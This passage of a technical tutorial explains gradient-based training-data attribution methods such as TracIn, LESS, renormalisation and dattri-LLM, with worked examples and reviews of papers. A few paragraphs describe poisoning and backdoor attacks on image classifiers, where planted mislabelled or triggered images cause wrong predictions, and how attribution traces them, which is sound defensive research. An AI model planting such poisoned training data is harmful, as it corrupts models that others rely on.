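| 10 masks of 512 | 0.680 | 0.526 | 0.437 | 10 s |
| 10 masks of 8,192 | 0.762 | 0.639 | 0.633 | 28 s |
| All | 0.845 | out of memory | out of memory | 1,137 s |

Heavy compression lowers accuracy here, but not in every case. For an influence-function method in the same tests, projection lowered the correlation from 0.402 to 0.303 on OLMo-3-7B but raised it slightly on GPT-2, from 0.664 to 0.699.

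### A cheaper projection for linear layers

In a linear layer with m outputs and n inputs, the gradient on one example is the outer product of g, the slopes of the loss with respect to the outputs, and f, the input features. Projecting its mn entries down to d numbers with a single random matrix takes about mnd multiplications. Pruthi and colleagues instead project g and f separately, each down to √d numbers with its own random matrix, and take the outer product of the results. This also gives d numbers, but the number of multiplications is proportional to (m + n)√d, and the full gradient is never built.

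The dot product of two gradients compressed in this way is

$$(G_1 g_i\cdot G_1 g_t)\,(G_2 f_i\cdot G_2 f_t)$$

Each factor is unbiased. Because $G_1$ and $G_2$ are independent, the average of the product is the product of the averages, which is the exact score. (The appendix to the TracIn paper asks for $GG^\top$ to average to the identity, but the argument needs $G^\top G$.)

The last layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet has 2,048 inputs and 1,000 outputs. Reducing its gradient to 1,600 numbers takes about 3.3 billion multiplications with ordinary projection, but about 122,000 when the gradient is projected from both sides.

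The two-sided projection is noisier than an ordinary one for some pairs of examples. Suppose two examples have identical slopes but perpendicular features, so their true score is zero. If both gradients have length 1, an ordinary projection to 4,096 numbers has a typical error of 0.016. The two-sided version uses 64 numbers for each factor, and its typical error is about 0.13.

### Searching the gradients and storing them

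Joining each example's gradients from all checkpoints into one long vector makes a TracInCP score a single dot product. Pruthi and colleagues therefore suggest loading these vectors into a library for *approximate nearest-neighbour search*, which finds the best matches without comparing the query with every stored vector. To explain a new prediction, one builds the same kind of vector for the test example and runs the search. Reversing the sign of the test vector finds opponents instead of proponents.

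For the last layer, one could instead store g and f and compute exact scores with only m + n multiplications per pair. But each score would then be a product of two dot products, and standard search software is designed for scores that are a single dot product.

In the ImageNet experiment, each compressed gradient had 1,472 numbers. At 4 bytes per number, the gradients of all the training images at the three checkpoints take up

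$$1{,}280{,}000 \times 3 \times 1{,}472 \times 4 \approx 22.6\ \text{GB}$$

Full last-layer gradients would need about 31 TB. Storing g and f separately would take about 47 GB, so exact scores would have required only twice the storage, but they would not have allowed the fast search.

Language models need far more space. Qwen2.5-7B has 7.62 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues compute gradients for 196 of its linear layers and compress each layer's gradient to 64 × 64 numbers. The next table shows the space that one million training sequences would need at a single checkpoint, at 2 bytes per number.

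| What is stored | Numbers per sequence | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Full gradient | 7.62 billion | 15,240 TB |
| 64 × 64 numbers for each of 196 layers | 802,816 | 1.6 TB |
| 64 × 64 numbers for one layer | 4,096 | 8.2 GB |

With 512 tokens (words or word fragments) per sequence, that is about half a billion tokens, a large amount for fine-tuning. A pretraining corpus of a trillion tokens would need about 3,100 TB even with compressed gradients, or 16 TB with only one layer.

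### The cancellation effect

Many researchers have restricted TracIn to the last layer to reduce computation. Yeh and colleagues (2022) argue that this is a poor choice for language data because of the *cancellation effect*, in which many training examples get large scores of opposite sign that offset each other. The scores of A and B cancel in this way once θ settles at 0.2.

Biases are especially prone to cancellation. A *bias* is a constant that a network adds to a unit's output whatever the input, so nearly every training example raises or lowers it. The bias may end up close to where it started, but every change still counts towards some example's score. By contrast, when a feature is usually zero, only the few examples that have it change the weight attached to it.

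To measure the effect for a set of parameters W, Yeh and colleagues define the *cancellation ratio*:

$$C(W) = \frac{\sum_c \eta_c \sum_i \lVert \partial L_i/\partial W_c\rVert}{\sum_c \lVert W_{c+1} - W_c\rVert}$$

Here c indexes the checkpoints and i the training examples. The numerator measures how hard the examples push on the parameters, and the denominator measures how far the parameters move. In the two-step run of the one-parameter model, the pushes at the start total 0.1 and θ moves by 0.06, so the ratio is about 1.7. Once θ settles, later checkpoints add to the numerator but not to the denominator, so the ratio keeps growing.

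Yeh and colleagues measured the ratio in a small convolutional network that sorts news articles from AG News. It was 16,789 for the biases and 2,555 for the weights. Only 102 of the network's 21,222 parameters outside the word embeddings were biases, but their summed gradient norm was larger than that of all the weights together. (Dividing the published totals gives ratios about 50 times higher than these, but the biases still come out between six and seven times above the weights.)

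They then tested TracIn by case deletion, averaging the change in the correct class's prediction score over several deletion sizes. Deleting proponents should lower this score and deleting opponents should raise it. Leaving the biases out of TracIn strengthened both expected effects, from −0.036 to −0.065 for proponents and from +0.011 to +0.046 for opponents, so Yeh and colleagues left the biases out of their later experiments.

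They also compared the layers of the same network. The second column below is the average cosine similarity between the gradients of two test examples.

| Layer used | Gradient cosine | Cancellation ratio | Proponents deleted | Opponents deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.035 | 1,863 | −0.077 | +0.045 |
| Second | 0.075 | 2,019 | −0.075 | +0.022 |
| Third | 0.21 | 3,126 | +0.012 | +0.006 |
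| Last | 0.23 | 2,966 | −0.016 | −0.032 |
| All | | 2,368 | −0.065 | +0.046 |

Using the first layer alone worked about as well as using all the layers. With the last layer, deleting supposed opponents made the prediction worse. Yeh and colleagues explain that different examples share much of their processing in later layers, so their gradients are more alike there.

The cosines support part of this explanation, since they suggest that later layers distinguish less well between examples. But a positive average cosine means that gradients tend to agree in direction, which makes them add up instead of cancelling, so the cosines are not direct evidence of cancellation. The ratios themselves differ by less than a factor of two across four layers.

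### TracIn on word embeddings

The first layer of a language model is usually the *word embedding* layer, a table with one vector of parameters for each word in the vocabulary. (Modern models use tokens, but the method is the same.) In BERT-base, a widely used language model from 2018, this table has 23 million parameters. A sentence's loss gradient is nonzero only for the words that occur in the sentence. The dot product of two such gradients is therefore a sum over the words that both sentences contain. At one checkpoint, leaving out the learning rate, Yeh and colleagues' *TracIn-WE* is

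$$\text{TracIn-WE}(z, z') = \sum_{w\,\in\, z\cap z'} \frac{\partial L(z)}{\partial \Theta_w}\cdot\frac{\partial L(z')}{\partial \Theta_w}$$

where $\Theta_w$ is the embedding of word w. (Their formula has a minus sign in front, but their examples follow the convention used here.)

The sum shows which words link two examples. One training comment, labelled non-toxic, contained both "too lazy to fix tags yourself" and "end it", and was an opponent of two toxic comments, mainly because of a different word in each case. Its score on a comment about someone "too lazy to remember anything" was −9.2, of which "lazy" contributed −7.6. Its score on a comment that mentioned "lazy days of summer" and ending one's life was −3.45, of which "end" contributed −3.12.

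TracIn-WE's scores depend on the context of shared words as well as their presence, because the gradient reaches the embeddings through all the higher layers. Yeh and colleagues showed this on a task where a model decides whether the first of two sentences implies the second. The word "not" contributed 0.34 to the similarity of two examples that used it to express dislike and had the same label. It contributed −0.12 when the labels differed, and only −0.05 when one example used "not" as part of "not only".

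Sentences that share no ordinary words can still get a nonzero score, because BERT adds the same start and end tokens to every input. These two tokens contributed 1.15 to the score for "I don't like him" and "She doesn't love to read", each paired with a first sentence that implied it. They contributed −0.05 for an unrelated example about learning the piano.

Yeh and colleagues fine-tuned BERT models on three tasks and RoBERTa, a similar later model, on one of them. On AG News and the toxicity data, they deleted between 10 and 100 proponents of each test example and retrained ten times for each number deleted. On MNLI, a much larger dataset of sentence pairs, they deleted up to 5,000. The table shows the average change in the prediction score, where lower is better. The word-overlap baseline replaces feature similarity with a count of shared words, weighted toward rare words.

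| Task and model | TracIn, last layer | Word overlap | TracIn-WE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, BERT | −0.021 | −0.090 | −0.166 |
| Toxicity, BERT | −0.013 | −0.067 | −0.100 |
| MNLI, BERT | +0.006 | −0.004 | −0.198* |
| Toxicity, RoBERTa | +0.001 | −0.001 | −0.030 |

\* Using only the ten word positions with the largest gradients in each sentence.

The advantage over the last layer is large for BERT. The overlap baseline achieved more than half of TracIn-WE's effect on AG News and toxicity, so much of the gain there may come from matching words. Matching words can't explain the gain on MNLI, where the overlap baseline had almost no effect. The RoBERTa result is weak because the standard deviations are about 0.015, half the size of the effect.

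Yeh and colleagues also ran a control with the 5,000 toxicity training comments that shared the fewest words with each test comment. TracIn-WE scored −0.018, compared with −0.006 for the last layer. Its score was +0.003 without the start and end tokens and other common words, so these tokens were essential.

Yeh and colleagues kept the embeddings fixed during training, because otherwise deleting the training examples that any method selected did not change the predictions. TracIn-WE still beat last-layer gradients, which fits poorly with the cancellation explanation, since parameters that never move have an infinite cancellation ratio. Word-embedding gradients may be useful because they describe a sentence well, whether or not the embeddings cancel less.

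TracIn-WE is also slower. In the convolutional network, scoring one test example against 50,000 training examples took about 20 seconds, compared with 0.4 seconds for the last layer. Keeping only the ten word positions with the largest gradients saved storage and gave similar results.

The title *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* is broader than the paper's evidence. Yeh and colleagues limit their claim about the last layer to networks trained as a whole to produce a classification score. They say it may not hold when only the last layer is fine-tuned or when the model generates text. They also did not test every type of data and model.

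### Which layers work in larger language models

In *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, Vitel and Chhabra (2025) tested the claim on models with up to 7 billion parameters. They added wrong labels to eight language-understanding datasets, fine-tuned each model, and scored the training examples using each group of layers separately. They then removed the lowest-scoring 30 percent and retrained, repeating each setup ten times.

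The embeddings had the lowest cancellation ratio, in line with the earlier theory, but the ratio had little or no correlation with accuracy after filtering. The best layers varied by model. TracIn worked best on the embeddings of RoBERTa-Large, on layers 7 to 13 of Qwen-2.5 1.5B, and on the first eight of the 32 layers of Mistral 7B. On Mistral, accuracy was 10 to 15 percent higher with the best layers than with the worst layer, usually the classification head. On Llama-3.2 1B, no layer or method beat removing examples at random.

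Vitel and Chhabra also prove that parameters with extreme cancellation can help. Suppose a mislabelled example pushes a weight up and a clean one pushes it down by the same amount. The weight doesn't move, so its cancellation ratio is infinite. But if a validation example pushes the weight in either direction, its dot products with the two training examples have opposite signs and separate them perfectly.

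The poor results for the classification head may come partly from how the scores were combined. Averaging over validation examples lets a few very large scores dominate. Vitel and Chhabra tried voting instead. Each correctly predicted validation example gives the most votes to the training example with the lowest score, one fewer to the next, and so on. With voting, TracIn on the classification head rose from 12th to joint 1st on Mistral, and from 10th to 2nd on RoBERTa-Large.

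Gu and colleagues also chose middle layers. They look for a layer whose gradients are large but change little when someone rewords an example without changing its content. Depending on the task, this rule picked a layer from 12 to 16 of the 32 in LLaMA-2-7B, and from 18 to 23 of the 36 in Qwen3-4B. Selecting fine-tuning data with one such layer gave slightly better models than using gradients from all layers. Averaging the scores of several layers improved results by at most 0.22 percentage points over using one layer.

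These results suggest that one middle layer is often enough for choosing or filtering training data, which would cut storage considerably. They don't settle which layer best explains a single prediction, because neither study repeated Yeh and colleagues' deletion test for individual test examples.

### Software for large models

dattri-LLM, released in September 2026, is a software library that computes gradients for individual training examples in large language models. It can record them during an ordinary training run and save them for later use, without changes to the training code.

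Much of the library's speed comes from choosing how to represent each gradient. For a sequence of T tokens, the gradient in a linear layer is a sum of T outer products, one per token. The library can keep the two factors for every token or add up the outer products into a full matrix. Both give the same scores but require different amounts of compute and memory.

In a Qwen2.5-7B layer with 3,584 inputs and 18,944 outputs, comparing one pair of 512-token sequences takes about 6 billion multiplications with the factors and 70 billion with the full matrices. Comparing 64 sequences with 64 others takes about 24 trillion with the factors but only 5 trillion with the matrices, because dattri-LLM builds each matrix once and reuses it. For every layer, dattri-LLM estimates how much computation each method requires and uses the one that requires less.

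Liu and colleagues compared it with three other libraries on four H200 GPUs with 141 GB of memory each. The table shows how many 512-token training sequences each library scored per second using plain gradient dot products at one checkpoint.

| Model size (parameters) | dattri-LLM | Bergson | LogIX | Kronfluence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 613 | 68.8 | 65.8 | 177 |
| 3 billion | 186 | 43.2 | 34.8 | 64.4 |
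| 14 billion | 49.9 | 24.6 | 17.2 | out of memory |
| 110 billion | 6.9 | 4.9 | out of memory | out of memory |

Liu and colleagues report that dattri-LLM has 3.2 times the throughput of the fastest competitor, averaged over all the methods and model sizes they tested. For plain dot products on the largest model, its throughput is only 1.4 times Bergson's. The advantage also depends on the setup. On a 410-million-parameter model with equal batch sizes and compression, dattri-LLM took 41 seconds and Bergson took 39. The advantage is clearer for influence functions with approximate Hessians, where dattri-LLM was the only one of the four libraries to run on the 72- and 110-billion-parameter models.

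At 6.9 sequences per second, scoring a million sequences with the 110-billion-parameter model would take about 40 hours per checkpoint. A trillion tokens would take about nine years on the same four processors. Liu and colleagues measured only speed and memory with the 110-billion-parameter model. The largest model on which they checked scores against retraining had 7 billion parameters.

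## What a gradient dot product rewards: size, optimiser and answer format

A high gradient dot product doesn't always mean that a training example is relevant to the test example. The training example may just have a large gradient, or the optimiser may have taken a different step from the one the formula assumes. In language models, two examples can also have similar gradients because their answers share a format.

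### Large gradients rank high everywhere

The dot product of two gradients u and v is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them:

$$u\cdot v = \lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert\cos(u,v)$$

The cosine between two gradients depends only on their directions. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

Suppose a model has two parameters, and two test examples have perpendicular gradients, (1, 0) and (0, 1). The table lists scores for three training examples at one checkpoint.

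| Training gradient | Dot product, first test | Cosine, first test | Dot product, second test | Cosine, second test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P = (6, 8) | 6.0 | 0.60 | 8.0 | 0.80 |
| Q = (1.2, 0.5) | 1.2 | 0.92 | 0.5 | 0.38 |
| R = (0.5, 1.2) | 0.5 | 0.38 | 1.2 | 0.92 |

P ranks first by dot product for both test examples because its gradient is almost eight times as long as the others. Ranking by cosine instead puts Q first for one and R first for the other. If the second test gradient were (0, −1), P would have the most negative dot product with it. Examples with large gradients can therefore take up both the top and the bottom of the dot-product ranking for many unrelated test examples.

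Outliers and misclassified examples often rank high for this reason. Conversely, gradient-based methods give low scores to examples that the model fits well, however much it learned from them. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) call this the *low-loss penalty* in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*. They prove that, for a model with one output and a squared or logistic loss, the loss also has a steeper slope with respect to the output when it is higher.

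The size of the full gradient also depends on how strongly the parameters affect the output, so an example with a higher loss doesn't always have a larger gradient. In the one-parameter model at θ = 0.2, the loss is 0.32 on A and 0.08 on B, but both gradients have size 0.8 because B's input is twice as large.

The penalty can hide a whole group of similar examples. Hammoudeh and Lowd trained image classifiers on 10,000 photographs of frogs and aeroplanes, plus 150 handwritten zeros labelled "aeroplane". These classifiers labelled every test zero as an aeroplane. Classifiers trained without the zeros did little better than chance on handwritten digits, so the 150 images were clearly responsible.

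The zeros were so easy to learn that their losses were generally several orders of magnitude lower than those of the photographs. As a result, none of the four methods (influence functions, representer points, TracIn and TracInCP) consistently ranked zeros among the five most influential training images for a test zero. The methods that use only the final model did worst because they miss the early steps, when the zeros still had a high loss.

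### Dividing by the length

The proposed correction, *renormalisation*, divides each gradient by its length. For TracInCP this gives a sum of cosines, which Hammoudeh and Lowd call gradient aggregated similarity (GAS):

$$\text{GAS}(z, z') = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i \cos\big(\nabla_\theta L(z, \theta_{t_i}),\, \nabla_\theta L(z', \theta_{t_i})\big)$$

After renormalisation, every method consistently placed zeros in the top five, and GAS ranked them best.

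The length of the test gradient also matters when dot products are summed over several checkpoints. It tends to be largest early in training and at checkpoints where the model predicts a different class from its final one. Those checkpoints can dominate the sum unless each dot product is divided by this length.

A few layers can dominate a gradient in the same way. Hammoudeh and Lowd also studied *backdoor attacks*, in which an attacker plants training images containing a small pattern that later triggers a wrong prediction. In their network, the first and last layers held 0.04 percent of the parameters but accounted for more than half the length of the attacked image's gradient. Dividing the whole gradient by its length does not correct this imbalance, so they also tried normalising each layer separately.

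Renormalisation also helped on ordinary data. For test images that the model sometimes misclassified, Hammoudeh and Lowd removed the top-ranked training images and retrained 20 times. At every deletion size, the renormalised rankings raised the average error rate at least as much as the original rankings did. Hammoudeh and Lowd left representer points out of this comparison because removing the method's top-ranked examples had less effect than removing examples at random.

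Despite these gains, renormalisation discards information about how far each training step moved the parameters. In the one-parameter model every gradient is a single number, so the cosine can only be +1 or −1. At the θ = 0.06 checkpoint, the TracInCP scores of +0.795 for A and −0.203 for B become +0.1 and −0.1. These scores no longer estimate the fall in loss, and an example that barely changed the model can score as high as one that changed it a lot.

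For representer points, renormalisation keeps only the sign of each example's weight. With λ = 0.25, A's share of the prediction changes from +2.5 to +3 and B's from −2.0 to −6. The new shares add up to −3 instead of the prediction, 0.5. In a classifier with several classes, the formula uses the derivative for the training example's own label, which always has the same sign, so the renormalised score is just the similarity of the features.

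Hammoudeh and Lowd stress that large gradients do have a large influence on the model. They distinguish *global* influence, which affects many predictions, from *local* influence, which mainly affects a few. The cosine is suited to finding what is specific to one prediction. For data cleaning, however, a mislabelled example that damaged a hundred predictions should be listed as influential for all of them. The cosine also cannot rank examples by self-influence, which relies on gradient size, because every gradient has a cosine of 1 with itself.

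### Diffusion models, where size is partly luck

A *diffusion model* generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it over many timesteps. During training, the code picks a random timestep for each image, adds the matching amount of noise, and has the model predict that noise. *Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends TracIn to this setting. The method takes the training image's gradient at the timestep and with the noise used in training, and averages the test image's gradient over many timesteps and several samples of noise.

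The gradients tended to be larger at the noisier timesteps, so an image's score depended partly on which timestep it happened to get. Xie and colleagues examined a model trained on 10,000 paintings. In a sample of 50, a painting's gradient tended to rank higher in size the closer its timestep was to the one that gave it the largest gradient, with a correlation of 0.7.

They also took 500 paintings with scores close to zero for a test image and recomputed each score at the timestep with the largest gradient. The paintings rose by an average of 4,287 places when ranked by the size of their scores. A random reshuffle would have raised them by more, about 4,750 places, if they started as the lowest 500 of the 10,000. The experiment shows that the scores depend heavily on the timestep, but it can't show on its own that large gradients are the reason.

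Xie and colleagues found more direct evidence in a second experiment, where they trained a model on 5,000 photographs of aeroplanes and 200 handwritten zeros. TracIn often listed zeros as the top proponents of an aeroplane, and did worse than random selection, which would pick an aeroplane 96 percent of the time. The highly ranked zeros had timesteps at or near the ones that gave them the largest gradients. *Diffusion-ReTrac*, which divides the training gradient and each test gradient by its length, traced both kinds of image correctly.

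To measure overlap, they counted how many different training images appeared across the top-ten proponent lists of 16 test images.

| Dataset | TracIn | Diffusion-ReTrac |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA (faces) | 31% | 96% |
| ArtBench-2 (paintings) | 29% | 81% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 59% | 90% |
| CIFAR-10 | 73% | 86% |

The TracIn lists for faces are suspiciously similar, but lists that differ aren't necessarily correct. Random lists drawn from 100,000 faces would hardly overlap, so they would score close to 100 percent.

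The case for normalising is stronger here than for outliers, because the timestep is not a property of the image. Still, an image that happened to get a large-gradient timestep did move the parameters further in that run. Whether this should count depends on whether one wants to explain that run or the image's typical contribution. For the typical contribution, one could also average the training gradient over many timesteps, which would remove the effect of the random timestep but keep real differences in gradient size between images.

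### How an Adam step differs

TracIn's formula assumes plain gradient descent, but engineers usually train language models with Adam, which keeps two running averages for every parameter: m, the average gradient, and v, the average squared gradient. If g is the current gradient, Adam updates them as

$$m \leftarrow \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)\,g, \qquad v \leftarrow \beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2)\,g^2$$

and then moves each parameter by $-\eta\, m/\sqrt{v}$. (It also corrects for both averages starting at zero and adds a tiny constant to avoid division by zero.)

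Adam divides by √v, so parameters with small gradients take steps about as large as those with big ones. Suppose the first training example has the gradient (10, −0.1) and the test example has (1, 5). Their dot product is 10 − 0.5 = 9.5, which makes the training example a strong proponent. On Adam's first step, however, m/√v is just the sign of each entry, (1, −1), and its dot product with the test gradient is 1 − 5 = −4. A small step therefore raises the test loss, the opposite of what the plain formula predicts.

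The average m also mixes in earlier examples. With the usual β₁ of 0.9, the current gradient has a weight of only one tenth.

### LESS

Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, adapted TracIn to Adam in order to choose data for *instruction tuning*, which fine-tunes a language model on instructions paired with good answers. They had a pool of about 270,000 such pairs and a few examples of a target task, and wanted the 5 percent of the pool that would help most with that task. The method has four steps:

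1. **Warm up the model.** The first step fine-tunes the model on a random 5 percent of the pool for four passes, saving a checkpoint and Adam's averages after each pass. It uses *low-rank adapters* (LoRA), which freeze the original weights and add a product of two thin trainable matrices to selected layers. For Llama-2-7B this leaves 135 million trainable parameters, about 2 percent of the model.
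2. **Store the training updates.** At each checkpoint, LESS computes the update Γ = m/√v that Adam would make on each example in the pool. A random projection compresses each update to 8,192 numbers. Storing them all takes 17.7 GB.
3. **Score the pool.** LESS averages the plain gradients of the target examples within each subtask, such as one subject or language, and projects the result in the same way. It then adds up the cosines over the checkpoints, weighted by the average learning rate.
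4. **Select.** Each example in the pool keeps its highest score on any subtask, and the top 5 percent become the training set.

For a single target example z′, the score is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{4} \bar\eta_i \cos\big(\nabla_\theta L(z', \theta_i),\, \Gamma(z, \theta_i)\big)$$

The score uses Adam's update only for the training example, because the model is not updated on the target example. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026) restates the score in this asymmetric form.

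The warm-up avoids a circular problem. Selecting the data requires checkpoints and Adam averages, but the right ones come from training on the selected data.

Xia and colleagues use the cosine because the dot product favours short answers. The loss on an answer is averaged over its tokens, and longer answers tend to have smaller average gradients. They compared the two versions on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects), TydiQA (questions about passages in several languages) and BBH (reasoning tasks). The table shows Llama-2-7B's results, with the average token length of the selected data in brackets.

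| Selection | MMLU | TydiQA | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.5 (105) | 52.7 (105) | 38.9 (105) |
| LESS with dot product | 47.3 (11) | 52.3 (20) | 37.4 (19) |
| LESS with cosine | 50.2 (15) | 56.2 (44) | 41.5 (101) |

With the dot product, LESS did no better than random selection on TydiQA and worse than random selection on BBH. Switching to cosine similarity raised the average score by 3.6 points.

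The correction for Adam made less difference. In a version that used the whole pool for the warm-up, selecting with plain gradients gave an average of 49.7, compared with 50.5 for Adam's updates and 46.0 for random selection. Plain gradients did slightly better than Adam's updates on TydiQA. Replacing Adam's update with the sign of the gradient, a common approximation for early training, gave 47.8. Part of each Adam update can't help with selection, because the stored average m is the same for every example in the pool.

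Across three models and three benchmarks, training on the data selected by LESS always beat training on a random 5 percent of the pool. It beat training on the entire pool in five of the nine cases.

### Skills or answer formats?

Xia and colleagues claim that LESS "goes beyond surface form cues" and finds examples of the reasoning that the target task needs. Their evidence is a Bengali question about a passage, for which LESS chose an English question about a passage. A word-matching method and a method that compares the model's internal representations both chose Bengali text from unrelated tasks. This suggests that gradients do more than match the language. But the Bengali and English questions share a format as well as a kind of reasoning, so the example doesn't show whether LESS matched the reasoning or only the format. Xia and colleagues also report that the data selected for MMLU came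 mainly from a collection called FLAN V2, which they attribute to MMLU's multiple-choice format.

Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, separated task from format. They took five benchmarks, covering trivia, reading comprehension, school mathematics, science and predicting the output of code. They then rewrote each in seven answer formats:

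- two forms of yes-or-no judgement (True/False and Yes/No)
- four ways of labelling a choice of four options (A–D, a–d, W–Z and 1–4)
- JSON, a structured text format used by software

This gave 35 datasets, and Kim and colleagues computed gradients on 64 examples from each. They left out the word embeddings and the output vocabulary layer so that shared answer words could not by themselves make gradients similar. For each pair of datasets, they then averaged the cosine similarities between their examples' gradients.

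Gradients of individual examples are noisy, which lowers the average cosine between two datasets even when their typical gradients point the same way. One correction divides this average by $\sqrt{c_A c_B}$, where $c_A$ and $c_B$ are the average cosines between different examples within each dataset. For example, if $c_A = 0.25$, $c_B = 0.16$ and the average cosine between the datasets is 0.08, the corrected value is 0.08/0.2 = 0.4.

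The corrected cosine between different benchmarks was about 0.4 when they used the same type of format. For the same benchmark in different types of format it was about 0, no higher than for datasets that shared neither the benchmark nor the type of format. The pattern held in eight models from the OLMo, Pythia, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 families, with 1 to 13 billion parameters. It also held from early in pretraining to the final instruction-tuned models.

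The results clearly contradict the idea that gradients group examples by subject regardless of format, but they don't show that content is irrelevant. A dataset has a corrected cosine of 1 with itself by construction. Switching to another benchmark in the same format lowers this to about 0.4, so the benchmark matters a good deal when the format is fixed. Changing the format can also change the skill required, because judging whether a proposed answer is true differs from producing the answer, even if both rely on the same fact.

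Kim and colleagues also used simple rules to sort LESS's selected data by answer format. The rules agreed with human labels on 27 of 30 examples. In the data selected for each target, that target's own format was over-represented. The last column of the table is the product of the two columns before it.

| Target | Its answer format | Share of the pool | Over-representation | Share of the selection |
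|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | option letter | 0.9% | 3.7 times | about 3% |
| BBH | step-by-step reasoning | 3.2% | 2.4 times | about 8% |
| TydiQA | short answer | 25.1% | 1.9 times | about 48% |

The rules mostly did not count examples from a collection of worked reasoning as step-by-step. If all of those examples are counted, the figure for BBH falls to 1.7.

LESS favours examples in the target's format, but this accounts for little of its selection for MMLU. It selected fewer than a fifth of the available option-letter examples, and they made up only about 3 percent of the selection. The selection differed more from the pool in answer length. Long answers made up 68 percent of the pool but only about 14 percent of the MMLU selection. Using cosine similarity removes the advantage that short answers get from larger gradients, but short answers can still score higher when the target's answers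 are also short, because their gradients point in similar directions.

### Is the format effect an error?

TracIn estimates effects on the loss, and learning a format lowers the loss. Suppose a model answers with an option letter only 20 percent of the time, and picks the right letter in 40 percent of those cases. Its loss on the correct answer is

$$-\ln(0.2 \times 0.4) = -\ln 0.2 - \ln 0.4 = 1.61 + 0.92$$

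Multiple-choice questions on any subject can teach the model to answer with a letter, which removes the 1.61. A history question can therefore deserve a high score for a chemistry question. Kim and colleagues accept that data in the right format often improves benchmark results, but they object to reading the scores as a measure of shared skills.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the format effect persisted in instruction-tuned models, which should already be good at following formats. Choosing among listed options may use the same parts of the network whatever the subject, so learning the right answer to one question would also change how the model chooses answers to other questions.

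A lower loss also doesn't guarantee better answers. Xia and colleagues tested MMLU with five solved questions in the prompt, which already show the model the format, so further training on it may add little. They also found that validation loss and accuracy did not always improve together.

To test whether LESS is useful for choosing training data, it should be compared with a random selection that has the same mix of answer formats and lengths. Xia and colleagues did not include such a baseline. Kim and colleagues recommend comparisons that control for format, but they measured gradients and existing selections and did not train models on new ones. If the random selection did equally well, LESS would be a slow way to match formats, because computing its stored updates took 48 hours on an A100 GPU, while a few simple rules can sort the pool by answer format.

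## What tracing leaves out: effects through later training steps

TracIn measures how the test loss changes when a training step uses an example. Later steps can shrink that change, amplify it or pass it on to other parameters, but the example's score stays the same. So even if TracIn measures the change at every step perfectly, the score doesn't measure the effect of removing the example from training.

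In the two-step run of the one-parameter model, A's ideal TracIn score was +0.855 and the final test loss was 3.976. If training skips A, θ is still 0 at B's step. B's gradient is zero there, so θ stays at 0 and the final test loss is 4.500. Removing A therefore raises the loss by only 0.524. B comes last, so no later step alters its effect, and its removal effect equals its TracIn score of −0.331.

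A's TracIn score and removal effect differ by 0.331, the amount by which B's step raises the loss. TracIn subtracts this amount only from B's score, so the scores add up to the total fall in loss, 0.524. Removal effects subtract it from both examples' scores, so they add up to only 0.193.

### How a change reaches the end of training

Compare the actual run with one that starts from the same parameters and uses the same batches, but leaves out example z at step t. With one example per step, the parameters of the two runs then differ by $\delta = \eta_t\nabla L(z,\theta_t)$. At each later step k, both runs follow the gradient of the same loss, but from slightly different parameters. The Hessian $H_k$ of that step's loss describes how the gradient changes with the parameters, so the two gradients differ by about $H_k\delta_k$. After the step, the difference between the runs is

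$$\delta_{k+1} \approx \delta_k - \eta_k H_k\delta_k = (I - \eta_k H_k)\,\delta_k$$

where I is the identity matrix. Repeating this up to the last step and multiplying by the test gradient gives the estimated effect of leaving z out at step t:

$$\nabla L(z',\theta_T)^\top\,(I-\eta_{T-1}H_{T-1})\cdots(I-\eta_{t+1}H_{t+1})\;\eta_t\nabla L(z,\theta_t)$$

With batches of b examples, one divides by b. If training uses z several times, one adds up the terms for all its steps.

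Unlike first-order TracIn, this formula includes the product over later steps and takes the test gradient at the end of training instead of at step t. In the two-step run, B's Hessian is 4, so B's step multiplies A's parameter change by 1 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.6. The estimate for A is 0.1 × 8.46 × 0.6 = 0.508, close to the true 0.524. The remaining error comes from the curvature of the test loss.

In a direction with curvature h, a step multiplies the change by 1 − ηh, where η is the learning rate. The change stays the same in flat directions, shrinks where the loss curves gently upwards, and grows where the loss curves downwards. With a curvature of −2 and a learning rate of 0.1, for example, the multiplier is 1.2, so the change is about 38 times larger after 20 steps.

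Shrinkage builds up in the same way. Each full pass over A and B multiplies an earlier change by 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. In a run of ten passes, skipping only the first step on A would change the final θ by about 0.0002, although that step still has an ideal TracIn score of +0.855.

An example can also affect a prediction through later steps when its TracIn score is zero. Suppose a model adds up one weight for each word in a text, the correct output is always 1, and the weights start at 0. The model trains on "lazy" and then "lazy dog", with a learning rate of 0.5, and is tested on "dog". The step on "lazy" doesn't change the weight of "dog", so the TracIn score of "lazy" is zero. But it raises the weight of "lazy" to 0.5, so the model is already halfway to the correct output on "lazy dog". The step on "lazy dog" therefore raises the weight of "dog" by only 0.25 instead of 0.5. Leaving out "lazy"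 would lower the test loss from 0.281 to 0.125.

### Retracing the whole run

*Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD* (Hara, Nitanda and Maehara, 2019) derived this product and turned it into an algorithm. During training, the engineer saves the parameters, the learning rate and the list of batch members at every step. The algorithm then works backwards from the last step, carrying a vector u that starts as the final test gradient. At each step it scores every batch member by the dot product of u with the member's gradient, times η/b, and then multiplies u by I − ηH. This update needs only the product Hu, which standard software can compute without building H. One pass back through the saved steps scores all the training examples for one test example, or for the average loss on a validation set.

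Hara and colleagues compared the scores with the effects of actually removing training examples, using three datasets with 200 training examples each. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation. For logistic regression, the average tau was between 0.93 and 0.95, compared with 0.70 to 0.85 for influence functions. For a network with two layers of eight units, it was 0.75 on tabular data but only 0.45 on both newsgroup posts and handwritten digits. Influence functions scored 0.54, 0.37 and 0.27 on those three datasets, respectively.

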